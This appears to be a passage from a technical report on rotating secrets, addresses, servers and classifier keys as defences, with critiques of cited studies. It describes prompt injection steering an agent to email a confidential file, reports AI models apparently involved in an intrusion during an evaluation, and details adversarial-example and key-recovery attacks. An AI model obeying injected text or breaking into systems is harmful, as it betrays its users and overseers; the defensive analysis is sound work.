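The industry has chosen a limit shorter than 90 days. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple proposed the change, and Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it. Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period* that the ballot had taken effect on 16 May 2025. GlobalSign, which sells certificates, gives the dates in its *Upcoming Changes to TLS Validity FAQs*.

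| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Maximum reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The last column shows how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. As of October 2026, the 200-day limit applies to new certificates. Stanford University points out that certificates issued before the change keep working, so a 398-day certificate from early March 2026 will last until April 2027. In July 2026, the CA/Browser Forum (2026) published a ballot to remove a 398-day figure from its separate rules for extended-validation certificates, which its general rules had already superseded.

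The CA/Browser Forum's case for shorter certificate lifetimes rests only partly on stolen keys. The information in a certificate is accurate when an authority issues it but becomes less reliable as domains and companies change hands. Authorities also issue some certificates by mistake, and a short lifetime limits the harm. If researchers find a weakness in a widely used algorithm, sites can switch to another more quickly when all certificates expire soon. The Forum considers revocation a useful supplement to short lifetimes but too unreliable to depend on.

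Frequent renewal also prepares site owners for emergencies. The Forum's rules have always required authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, which implies that owners should be able to replace one within a day. According to the ballot text, many are not set up to do this. An owner whose software renews certificates every few weeks is much more likely to be able to replace one that quickly than an owner who renews them by hand once a year.

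Renewing a certificate does not necessarily change the key, however, because the owner can ask the authority to certify the same public key again. A thief who copied the private key can then keep using it with the new certificate, which the server sends to every visitor. Shorter certificate lifetimes protect against this kind of theft only if the owner's software generates a new key at each renewal.

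### Short-lived tokens

If secrets expire quickly enough, the issuer may not need a way to revoke them. Ristić's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* describes certificates that last up to seven days and carry no revocation information. Programs that call other programs can use a similar approach.

Traditionally, a developer creates an API key and pastes it into the program's settings, where it may stay for years. With short-lived tokens, the program has no permanent key. When the running program, called a workload, starts, the platform it runs on, such as a cloud provider, gives it a signed statement of its identity. The workload sends this statement to a token service, which checks the signature, looks up what the workload is allowed to do, and issues a token that lasts for, say, an hour. The workload requests a new token before the old one expires.

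A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes to use it, compared with 45 days for a key on a 90-day schedule. Short lifetimes help most with accidental leaks. A token that ends up in a log file or a public code repository will probably have expired before anyone finds it, whereas a permanent key will still work. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who controls the machine, because the intruder can request new tokens just as the workload does.

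The token service also has its own secret key for signing tokens, and a thief who steals it can make as many tokens as they like. Short-lived tokens thus replace many long-lived secrets, scattered among developers, with a few that one team can guard. The best way to protect those few is to make them impossible to copy. At its highest level of login assurance, NIST requires the private key to be kept in protected hardware from which it can't be exported. An intruder may still be able to use the key while connected to the machine, but can't copy it to use elsewhere.

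### Model APIs, stored weights and agents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to replace credentials quickly in July 2026 after an intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. OpenAI (2026) later said that its own models had been involved, during an evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the vulnerability, removed the intruder from its systems, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and rotated the affected credentials. It also began a wider precautionary rotation and advised users to rotate their access tokens.

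Rebuilding the machines mattered as much as replacing the credentials, because an intruder who was still present could have copied the new credentials. Scheduled rotation would have helped little, because the intruder moved through several clusters of machines over a weekend, and a key on a 90-day schedule has about a 2% chance of changing in any two days.

A host can revoke only the credentials it issued. TechTarget reported an earlier incident in which Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets belonging to users of Spaces, its service for running applications. The company revoked Hugging Face tokens that it found among those secrets and emailed the affected users. But users can also store other companies' API keys in Spaces, and those keys work until their owners or issuers cancel them. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting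 platform*, the company also advised everyone to refresh their keys and consider fine-grained tokens, which permit only the actions their owner selects. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token before it is rotated.

A stolen key for a model API lets the thief run queries at the victim's expense and in the victim's name. The thief doesn't always have to break in to get the key, because developers sometimes publish code with a key still in it. A developer who does this has to revoke the key, because deleting it from the code leaves it in the repository's history and in any copies already made.

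Revoking a stolen credential ends the thief's access, but the thief can still use what they have learned. A query attack that needs 1,000 queries to a classifier and sends one a second takes about 17 minutes. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment in its lifetime has a 72% chance of finishing the attack before the token expires. Any adversarial example that the attack produces will still work after the token has expired.

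Stored model weights are harder to protect by rotation, because a thief needs to copy them only once. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to download at one gigabit a second, so a thief would need at least three one-hour tokens if the storage service keeps checking them during the download. At ten gigabits a second, the download takes 13 minutes and one token is usually enough. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key protects only the new copy, and someone who has the old encrypted file and the old key can still read it.

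AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, need credentials for that software. A developer can give an agent a token that expires at the end of the task and opens only the folders the task requires, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. But an attacker can use prompt injection to misuse the token without stealing it. For example, text on a web page might lead the agent to email a confidential file to a stranger, using its own valid token. Issuing a new token every minute would not prevent this, but denying the agent access to the file or to email would.

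Rotation also does not stop a paying customer who is looking for adversarial examples, because they receive each new key. The company can give every customer a separate key, count the queries made with each, and revoke any key whose queries look like a search along the classifier's decision boundary. This may slow the attacker down, at least until they open another account.

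## Moving endpoints and replacing servers

A company can keep the same keys and change where its service is, how traffic gets there, or which machine handles requests. These changes can disrupt an intruder who is exploring a network or hiding on a server, but they don't alter the model or its errors.

### Changing addresses

Attackers often start by scanning a network to find which IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines) are in use and what software the machines run. Changing the addresses makes the scan results out of date, but it can also cut off customers. One older scheme reassigned addresses through DHCP, the protocol that temporarily assigns them to machines. According to *LLM* (2026), a paper on predicting attackers' scans (the title doesn't stand for "large language model"), this scheme could interrupt open connections and allowed at most one change every 15 minutes.

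Newer schemes keep each machine's real address unchanged and give the machine a temporary virtual address, which the network translates to the real one. *Towards Zero-Trust 6GC* (2023) describes a design in which the controller refuses requests sent to the real address, so an attacker gains nothing by discovering it.

Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026), in *Resource versus Responsiveness*, tested a scheme of this kind on a software-defined network, where one central program, the controller, tells all the switches how to forward traffic. It works as follows:

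1. Every 60 seconds, the controller gives each machine a new virtual address from a pool of 6,000. It publishes the whole list at once, so no client sees a half-updated version.
2. A client looks up the machine's current address just before connecting.
3. The switch has no rule for the client's first packet, so it asks the controller, which works out a route and installs rules along it. The last switch on the route replaces the virtual address with the real one.
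4. The controller keeps the old address working for connections that are already open. New connections use the new address.
5. When no connection has needed an old address for five seconds, the controller deletes its rules. After another 30 seconds, the address returns to the pool.

Chakkour and colleagues ran this on 500 emulated machines with three different controller programs. Two of the programs kept every long-lived connection open through the changes. The third, Ryu, lost three out of 2,500, all while the client was still connecting. It kept only 96.8% when there was a lot of other traffic. Ryu does all its work in a single thread, so new connections can wait while it updates addresses, and one waited nearly a second. It also used far less memory than the others. The tests measured only performance and included no attacks.

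An attacker whose information is out of date has to find the machine again. With 6,000 addresses, an attacker sending 150 probes a second could try them all in 40 seconds, before the next change. An attacker doesn't need to scan if they can look up the address the way clients do.

Keeping connections open also helps attackers who have already connected. If an attacker sent a classifier 1,000 queries over a single connection, one a second, the address would change about 17 times during the attack, and the attacker wouldn't have to reconnect.

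### Why a public model API gains little

Customers of a public service need to know its address. Anthropic's developer documentation page *IP addresses* lists fixed addresses for its API so that customers can allow them through their firewalls, and the company promises that they "will not change without notice". If the company changed them every minute, those firewalls would block the service.

A provider could give customers a domain name instead, and their software would look up the current address automatically. But the lookup would work for every customer, including one searching for adversarial examples.

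A hard-to-find address might give more protection to a service that few people are supposed to use. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, but also relied on the access of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

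If the account is right, a long random address would have prevented the guess, even if it never changed. Moving the model to a new address would have helped if the old one had leaked, but not against a contractor whose account could look up the new one. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. With that many users, checking who is connecting matters much more than hiding the address.

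Providers have more freedom to move their internal machines, such as the servers that store model weights, because customers don't connect to them directly.

### Changing network paths

A defender can change the route that traffic takes to a machine instead of changing the machine's address. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed for this on a small emulated company network. Four switches connect an attacker, a public web server, an internal application server, a database and an office computer. At a fixed interval, a controller picks an available route at random. The attacker wants to copy data from the database and knows that the network changes but not when.

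There are three attack scenarios. In the first, remote code execution, the attacker exploits a flaw to run their own commands on the web server, then breaks into the application server and finally the database. In the second, server-side request forgery, the attacker tricks the web server into sending requests to the application server. This saves a round of scanning because the web server is already connected to the application server. In the third, the attacker logs in to the web server with stolen credentials and continues from there.

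Farhad and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attack | No changes | Every 30 seconds | Every 20 seconds | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Server-side request forgery | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Stolen credentials | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |

Farhad and colleagues computed their attack success rates from a formula, according to their appendix, although they also say that they ran the attacks from start to finish with real network traffic. They don't report how many attacks succeeded. They mention ten runs when discussing latency and service interruptions, but ten runs couldn't have produced a success rate of 4%, because a single success would give 10%.

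The formula assumes that the attacker needs three seconds to scan and five to exploit what they find, and that the attempt fails if the route changes during those eight seconds. If the route changes every T seconds, the chance of finishing in time is (T − 8)/T, as for a query attack that starts at a random moment. For T = 10, this is 20%. The first attack has to succeed twice, once against the application server and once against the database, so its success rate is 0.20² = 4%. For T = 30, the chance is 73% for each step and 0.73² = 54% for both. Server-side request forgery needs only one success, so its rate stays at 20% and 73%. Stolen credentials save two seconds, which gives a rate of 0.40² = 16% for T = 10.

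The 4% therefore depends on its assumptions, and the timings are doubtful. Farhad and colleagues' own results show scans of 15 to 21 seconds for most links, not the three seconds assumed. With a 20-second scan, the formula would give no successes for changes every 10 or 20 seconds, and about 3% for changes every 30 seconds. For a faster attacker, who scans in two seconds and exploits in three, they calculate a 25% success rate even with changes every 10 seconds. An attacker who can start immediately after a change would always finish in time at all three intervals, because the attack takes eight seconds and the shortest interval is ten.

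It is also unclear why a new route should make the attack fail. The servers keep the same addresses and flaws, and the network still has to deliver traffic to them. An attacker who has found a vulnerable server can send it an exploit without knowing which switches the packets will pass through. Changing routes seems more likely to hinder someone eavesdropping on one link or flooding it with traffic.

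Even if the assumptions are right, the defence mostly delays the attacker. Farhad and colleagues calculate that changes every 10 seconds lengthen the first attack from 63 seconds to 311, assuming the attacker rescans whenever the information goes out of date. By this calculation, an attacker who keeps trying will still get the data in about five minutes.

Overhead is easier to measure than attack success. Farhad and colleagues report that the controller's CPU use rose from 7.56% without changes to 11.23% with changes every 30 seconds and 14.90% with changes every 10 seconds. Memory use rose from 21% to 37% at the shortest interval. Ten runs produced no service interruptions. They average eight ratios, including CPU use, memory, latency and throughput, to get an overall overhead of 4.9%. However, all eight ratios are for 30-second changes, while they recommend 10-second changes. The same calculation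 with their 10-second figures gives about 23%.

Some of these figures may be estimates scaled from others, since separate measurements would be unlikely to match so neatly. The increase in CPU use at 10 seconds is exactly twice the increase at 30 seconds (7.34 percentage points against 3.67). At all three intervals, the attacker's scan of the web server takes exactly half as long with stolen credentials as with remote code execution, to the nearest hundredth of a second. Copying the data reportedly slowed from 2.5 seconds to nearly 14 with changes every 10 seconds, even though throughput on the link to the database went up.

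Regardless of the numbers, the second scenario shows that an attacker who works through a machine that is allowed to reach the target doesn't have to find the target. Model services include such a machine by design, because the public gateway has to pass customers' inputs to the model wherever it is running.

### Replacing servers

Replacing a server is meant to counter an intruder who has already got in. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines. It runs them in pods, each holding one or more containers (packaged programs), and starts each container from a stored template called an image. Kubernetes can start and delete pods automatically, so a defender can use it to replace them on a schedule.

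*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes regularly replacing the pods that serve AI models. An operator sets a rotation interval for each service, and a controller tracks each pod's age. When a pod reaches the limit, the controller tells Kubernetes to start a clean one from the original image and delete the old one. Customers connect to a stable address in front of the pods, so they shouldn't notice the change.

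The intruder loses any program running in the pod's memory and any files in temporary storage. The intruder also loses the connection to the pod, because the new pod has a different address. Sheriff and colleagues add that rotation cancels compromised credentials inside the pod, but this is true only if someone also revokes them.

The new pod starts from the same image, so it still has the vulnerability the intruder used to get in. By default, it also has the same configuration and attached storage, where the intruder may have left files. It loads the same model weights, so the model makes the same errors.

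Rotation also can't recover anything the intruder has already taken. Sheriff and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop a fast "smash and grab". If the company replaces the pod every hour, an intruder who needs 13 minutes to copy the model's weights and starts at a random moment has a 78% chance of finishing before the next replacement.

Sheriff and colleagues also warn that rotating pods too fast can hide an intruder. If the system deletes a compromised pod before anyone notices the break-in, it also deletes the evidence, and the intruder can infect the next pod soon afterwards. The operator would see a series of healthy new pods and might never look for the flaw that let the intruder in. The researchers recommend keeping audit records outside the pods and labelling planned replacements in the logs, so that monitoring tools don't confuse them with failures.

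*ADA* reports no measurements of how well its design works. It proposes metrics, such as the time taken to remove an intruder and the effect on service, but leaves quantifying the security benefit to future work. It also claims, without tests, that related changes to the system would counter model theft and prompt injection. Some of its authors work for companies in this business, including Sheriff at Cisco and Zsolt Nemeth at R6 Security, and the example configuration includes the domain name r6.dev. The design may still be sound, but *ADA* is better read as a proposal than as evidence that it works.

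### Repeating the attack on a new machine

*Don't Wait to be Breached!* (Torkura, Meinel and Kratzke, 2019) measures how long it takes to replace a whole cloud server by adding a new machine to a group and then deleting an old one. The median replacement took 81 seconds on Amazon's cloud, 175 seconds on Google's and ten minutes on Microsoft's. At ten minutes each, a company could make 432 replacements in 72 hours.

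Torkura and colleagues compare this with the 99 days that, according to an industry report, an intruder typically went undetected in 2016. Exploring a network to find the valuable systems can take weeks, so an intruder who lost access every few days would struggle to make progress, at least if they had to break in by hand each time.

Torkura and colleagues randomly choose which machine to replace next because a fixed order would be easier to predict. But random choice picks some machines repeatedly and misses others. In a group of 432, about 37% of the original machines would still be running after 432 replacements. A company could avoid this by shuffling the list and replacing every machine on it before shuffling again, though the last few machines in each round would be predictable.

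A more serious problem is that the new machines have the same vulnerabilities as the old ones. Torkura and colleagues point out that an intruder can script the attack and rerun it to regain control within seconds. If a company replaces a server every hour and the script takes ten seconds to break back in, the intruder has control more than 99% of the time. Even if the company replaced the server every minute, the intruder would have control for 50 seconds out of every 60.

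The intruder has to keep attacking, which gives the company more chances to notice. But replacing servers keeps an intruder out for long only if the company also fixes the flaw or changes the software enough to make the attack script fail.

Torkura and colleagues changed the software itself, using a code generator to help convert three of the four small services in PetClinic, a demonstration application, to other programming languages. A vulnerability scanner then found 24 possible weaknesses in the main gateway's code, down from 94, and six in its container image, down from 696. The researchers attribute the improvement to the new version having less code. A company could get that benefit by rewriting the gateway just once.

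The images for two of the other services had more vulnerabilities after the conversion than before. Torkura and colleagues also counted scanner findings instead of running attack scripts against both versions, so the test doesn't show how often a scripted attack would fail.

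## Secret keys built into a classifier

To change a model's errors, rather than just its address or server, a defender has to change the function it computes. One way is to scramble every input with a secret key K before it reaches the classifier. If t(x, K) is the scrambled input and f is a classifier trained on inputs scrambled in the same way, the service returns fₖ(x) = f(t(x, K)). An attacker who has f but not K will target f instead of fₖ, so the changes they make to an input should mostly fail to cause errors.

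### Shuffling an image in blocks

This kind of scrambling began as a way to protect private photographs. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) traces it to people who wanted to send pictures through social networks that recompress uploads. Standard encryption is more secure, but ordinary image software can't process the encrypted images. "Perceptual" encryption hides what a picture shows while leaving enough structure for software to compress it or learn from it.

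AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, turned the idea into a defence against adversarial examples. Their simplest version, pixel shuffling, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into square blocks of M × M pixels. Each pixel in a colour image has three values (red, green and blue), so a block has 3M² values.
2. Use the key to generate one random ordering of those 3M² positions.
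3. Rearrange the values in every block according to that ordering, but leave the blocks themselves where they are.
4. Train the classifier on images shuffled in this way, and shuffle each new image in the same way before classifying it.

For example, take a 2 × 2 block of a greyscale image, with pixel values 10 and 20 in the top row and 30 and 40 in the bottom row. Written as a list, the block is (10, 20, 30, 40). Suppose the key moves the first value to position 3, the second to position 1, the third to position 4 and the fourth to position 2. The shuffled list is (20, 40, 10, 30), so the classifier receives a block with 20 and 40 in the top row and 10 and 30 in the bottom row.

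Suppose an attacker works out that raising the classifier's first input would cause an error. With the right key, they would brighten the second pixel. If they have guessed a key that sends the third pixel to position 1, they will brighten the third pixel instead. The real key moves that pixel to position 4, where the change may do nothing useful.

Taran and colleagues had already used a secret key to shuffle pixels across the whole image. This allows far more orderings than shuffling within blocks, but it destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. When AprilPyone and Kiya tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 65%, compared with 95% for an unprotected model. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes, accuracy was only 10%. Shuffling within blocks reduces accuracy much less if the blocks are small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was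 94% with 2 × 2 blocks and 92% with 4 × 4 blocks, but 76% with 16 × 16 blocks.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried two methods that alter half of the values without moving any of them. The key determines which half. Bit flipping replaces a value v with 255 − v, so 10 becomes 245. FFX encryption replaces v with a number from a lookup table that a cipher generates.

### How well it worked without the key

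The main test used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. The attacker had the model's weights and knew how the defence worked, but had to guess the key. The table shows the results for 4 × 4 blocks. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the model misclassify.

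| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on normal images | PGD attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.45% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% |
| ImageNet | None | 73.70% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Pixel shuffling | 72.41% | 5.69% |
| ImageNet | Bit flipping | 72.63% | 6.56% |
| ImageNet | FFX encryption | 72.18% | 3.77% |

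These figures were high for 2020. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. A fast version of it scored 84% on normal CIFAR-10 images and 46% under the same attack, while the FFX model still scored 91% under attack. But the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model, which has no secret, and didn't have the key that the FFX model's defence depends on.

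The FFX result needs particular caution because PGD may have failed even if the model still has adversarial examples. PGD relies on a small change to a pixel producing a small, predictable change in what the classifier receives. A lookup table removes that predictability because it can send 100 and 101 to unrelated numbers. AprilPyone and Kiya note that attackers broke many earlier defences of this type, which had only hidden the model's slope.

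### Querying the service

AprilPyone and Kiya did not test the easiest way around the key, which is to use the model's answers under the correct key. They assume that the attacker never sees those answers. Even in their "black-box" tests, where the attacker sees only the model's answers, the attacker queries it with a guessed key.

That assumption doesn't fit a service that applies the key itself, because anyone can send it an ordinary image and receive fₖ(x). If the key is fixed, a query attack can therefore measure the slope of fₖ without knowing K, just as it could with any other fixed classifier. Two of the black-box attacks in the study fooled the unprotected CIFAR-10 model at least 99.9% of the time, and there is no obvious reason why they would do much worse against a keyed model that applied the key to their queries.

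AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways to deploy the defence. In the first, the provider keeps the key, as in a self-driving car. An attacker who can show pictures to the car's classifier and see its answers can run a query attack. In the second, the user has to supply the key with each request, as with an online image service. People without the key then can't get useful answers, but every customer has it, including any looking for adversarial examples.

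The second arrangement also uses the same secret both to defend the model and to control who can use it. A company can revoke one customer's API key without affecting the others, but a scrambling key works with only one trained model. If all customers share a model, they share its key, so shutting one out means retraining the model and sending everyone else a new key. A company would do better to issue ordinary API keys for access and keep the scrambling key to itself.

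### Searching for the key

An attacker with a copy of the weights can also try to find the key. A 4 × 4 colour block has 48 values, so pixel shuffling has 48! possible keys, or about 10⁶¹. Bit flipping has about 32 trillion, because the key only chooses which 24 of the 48 values to invert. AprilPyone and Kiya tried up to 20,000 random guesses, and attacks based on the best key found succeeded less than 5% of the time.

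They then tried improving a guessed key step by step. The attacker starts with a random key, measures the model's accuracy on 128 images, swaps two entries in the key, and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. Going through every pair takes 1,128 trials, so their ten rounds tested at most 11,280 keys, less than a billionth of those possible. Against bit flipping, attacks using the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time.

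It worked because a partly correct key gives partly correct results. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. A classifier can't easily have this property because, to be useful, it has to give similar answers for similar images.

The same search failed against pixel shuffling and FFX encryption, where attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. FFX encryption has exactly as many keys as bit flipping, so the number of keys can't explain the difference. Bit flipping on CIFAR-10 with other block sizes makes the point more starkly. These are the results for PGD with a guessed key and no search:

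| Block size | Possible keys | PGD attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 9.62% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.64% |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 84.34% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 98.98% |

The version with the most possible keys gave almost no protection. The version with 924 keys did much better in this test, although an attacker with the weights could try them all.

AprilPyone and Kiya point out that their step-by-step search needs the model's weights, and that a key found for one model doesn't work on another. The search was also fairly crude, because accuracy on 128 images can change only in steps of 0.8 percentage points, so a swap that helps slightly may not register. An attacker could instead use the model's confidence in the right answer, which responds to much smaller improvements. The failure of this one search method against pixel shuffling doesn't show that the key is safe.

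### How KIDS leaked its key

In other keyed systems, attackers have recovered the key from the system's answers alone. KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System), presented in 2010, learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags traffic that differs. Its secret key determines which characters it treats as boundaries between words. Both the learned model and the score for each message depend on those boundaries, so an attacker who doesn't know the key shouldn't be able to disguise an attack as normal traffic.

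The scores can reveal the key. Suppose, for simplicity, that any of the 256 byte values can be a boundary. There are then 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to guess. But the attacker can take two words that are common in normal traffic, join them with one byte value and send the result. If that byte is a boundary, KIDS finds two familiar words and gives a low anomaly score. If it isn't, KIDS finds one long, unfamiliar word and gives a higher score. Each query shows whether one byte value is a boundary, so 256 queries reveal the whole key.

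If the system reveals only whether it has raised an alarm, the attacker can first add unfamiliar text until the message is just below the alarm threshold. One more unfamiliar word will then set off the alarm, which therefore gives the attacker the same information as the score.

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, developed attacks that recover the key with a small number of queries in two realistic settings. They concluded that KIDS lacked the security properties its designers had claimed. The attacks require some feedback from the detector, so someone who sends traffic into a company's network and never learns how the detector reacted can't carry them out.

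Changing the key would help only if the defender could do it very quickly. In the simplified example, an attacker who sends one query a second recovers the whole key in just over four minutes, so the defender would have to relearn what normal traffic looks like every few minutes.

A leaked key can also leave the defender worse off than having no key. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) examined Anagram, a detector that learns which short sequences of bytes are normal. One version of Anagram uses a secret mask to vary how it processes each packet. An attacker who could send chosen inputs for a short time could recover the mask, and knowing it made evasion easier than it would have been without randomisation. The paper proposes a simple countermeasure.

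### Whether a new key gives new errors

Rotating the key makes old adversarial examples useless only if the model makes different errors under the new key, and some classifiers don't. A linear model with weights (3, 1) gives the input (2, 5) a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If a key swaps the two input values, training will swap the weights too, and the score is still 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. Adding 1 to the first value of the original input raises the score by 3 with or without the key, because the function from the original input to the score is the same.

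Kiya and colleagues scramble images in a way that preserves the distances between them, so several traditional kinds of classifier can learn from the scrambled images without losing accuracy. They describe this property as an advantage for privacy, but it would make the scrambling useless as a defence against adversarial examples, because every key would give a model with the same weaknesses.

Deep networks usually break this symmetry. The ResNet models that AprilPyone and Kiya used detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling changes which pixels are neighbours. They tested whether adversarial examples transfer between keys by training a substitute model with a different key and using its adversarial examples to attack the CIFAR-10 target. The attack succeeded 5.1% of the time for pixel shuffling, 1.5% for bit flipping and 6.4% for FFX encryption. After a key rotation, an attacker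 with examples made for the old key is in much the same position. On these figures, rotation would defeat about 19 in 20 of those examples.

It is less clear whether a key changes the errors of a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) uses one that cuts each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies the values in each patch by a table of learned weights. If the shuffled blocks fit inside the patches, rearranging that table cancels the shuffle exactly, just as swapping the two weights did in the linear model. So for every key, some version of the model makes the same errors as the original. Training may not arrive at that version, but nothing in the method prevents it.

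MaungMaung and colleagues (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the earlier paper) adapted a publicly available model to shuffled images in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They assumed an attacker who had the original model, the training data and a full description of the defence, but not the key or the adapted weights. The attacker could build adversarial examples on the original model or on a copy adapted with a guessed key, and could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

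| Adaptation | Block size | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack from the original model | Accuracy under attack from a model with another key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 85.10% | 0% | n/a |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 × 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 × 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 × 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
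| LoRA | 16 × 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The last column gives the best evidence here of what rotation would achieve. With full fine-tuning, adversarial examples made for another key barely reduced accuracy. With LoRA and 16 × 16 blocks, they worked on almost every image. Rotating keys in that system would replace one model with another that had nearly the same weaknesses. A defender who tested only against the original model would have missed this problem, because the LoRA models look perfectly safe in the previous column.

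MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the model's first layer adapt fully to the shuffling. Another possible factor is that shuffling doesn't change a block's total brightness, so a model that relies heavily on block totals will make similar errors under every key. An attacker could exploit this by adding the same amount to every value in a block, since shuffling has no effect on that change, whatever the key. None of the attacks in either paper was limited to changes of this kind, so their low success rates against pixel shuffling don't rule out such an attack.

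An attacker could also train substitute models with many different keys and look for changes that fool all of them. AprilPyone and Kiya tried something similar with 30 keys, but they appear to have applied all 30 to a single trained model. That model was trained on images shuffled with only one key, so the other keys probably gave the attacker little useful information. Training 30 separate models would be a fairer test, but it would take much more computation.

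The people who proposed these defences also chose the attacks to test them against, and their results date from 2020 and 2023. An outside team trying to break the defences might well report lower accuracy.

### The cost of changing the key

Changing a scrambling key takes longer than changing an API key, which takes effect in moments. The old classifier was not trained on inputs scrambled with the new key, so the defender first has to train or fine-tune another classifier.

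For the ImageNet model, full fine-tuning took MaungMaung and colleagues about 900 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips, or 60 chip-hours. LoRA took about 1,200 minutes on one chip, or 20 chip-hours, and trained less than 2% as many weights. But LoRA also produced the models whose errors carried over from one key to the next, so the saving in compute is of little use if the new key is meant to change the errors.

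Training each new model takes 15 hours, so the defender can't change keys faster than an attacker can complete a query attack. A change every 15 hours would interrupt only about 2% of 17-minute attacks that start at random times. Training models in parallel would allow faster changes, but a new key every 15 minutes would require 240 chips running continuously. Newer chips would reduce the training time and the number of chips needed, but the basic problem would remain because the attacker can also send queries faster.

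Changing the key makes more sense as a response to a leak. A company could train a spare model with a second key, store it separately, and switch to it if someone stole the first key. Without a spare, the company would have to either shut the service down for 15 hours or run a model whose key the attacker knew.

MaungMaung and colleagues propose giving each device, such as a phone or car, its own key and model instead of changing keys over time. An attacker who took one device apart couldn't use the resulting adversarial examples against the rest. This avoids frequent retraining, but the amount of initial training grows with the number of devices. Full fine-tuning for 1,000 devices would take 60,000 chip-hours, which is nearly two years on the four chips they used. A manufacturer could save money by sharing 20 keys among the 1,000 devices, but then breaking one device would expose the roughly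 50 that use the same key.

### Using several keys at once

A defender can also train several models with different keys and combine their answers. Taran and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called it "key-based diversified aggregation". In 2021, MaungMaung and Kiya proposed an ensemble of keyed models to counter black-box attacks. MaungMaung and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that models with different keys are diverse enough to combine.

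Suppose five models vote, and an adversarial example made with a different key has a 5% chance of fooling each one. If the models' errors were independent, the example would fool at least three of the five about 0.1% of the time. In practice, an example that exploits something the keys don't change, such as the brightness of a block, may fool all five.

Voting alone doesn't stop a query attack, because five fixed models with a fixed voting rule still form one fixed function. The attacker can send images to the whole system and measure how the combined answer changes. In 2023, Iijima and colleagues proposed a random ensemble of keyed vision transformers. Random selection can make the function differ from one query to the next without retraining, though an attacker can remove some of that variation by averaging the answers to repeated queries.

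## Switching between models and regenerating them

Training a new keyed classifier can take hours, while a query attack may take only minutes. A defender who wants faster changes can train several models beforehand and pick one at random for each query, or quickly make variations of one good model. Either way, the gain depends on how often an attack that fools one model also fools the others.

### Setting the odds

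Suppose a service has two models and an attacker has two ways of making adversarial examples. The table gives each model's accuracy under each attack.

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 20% |

If the service uses only one model, it should use B. The attacker will respond with attack b, leaving an accuracy of 20%. With A, the attacker would use attack a and leave only 10%.

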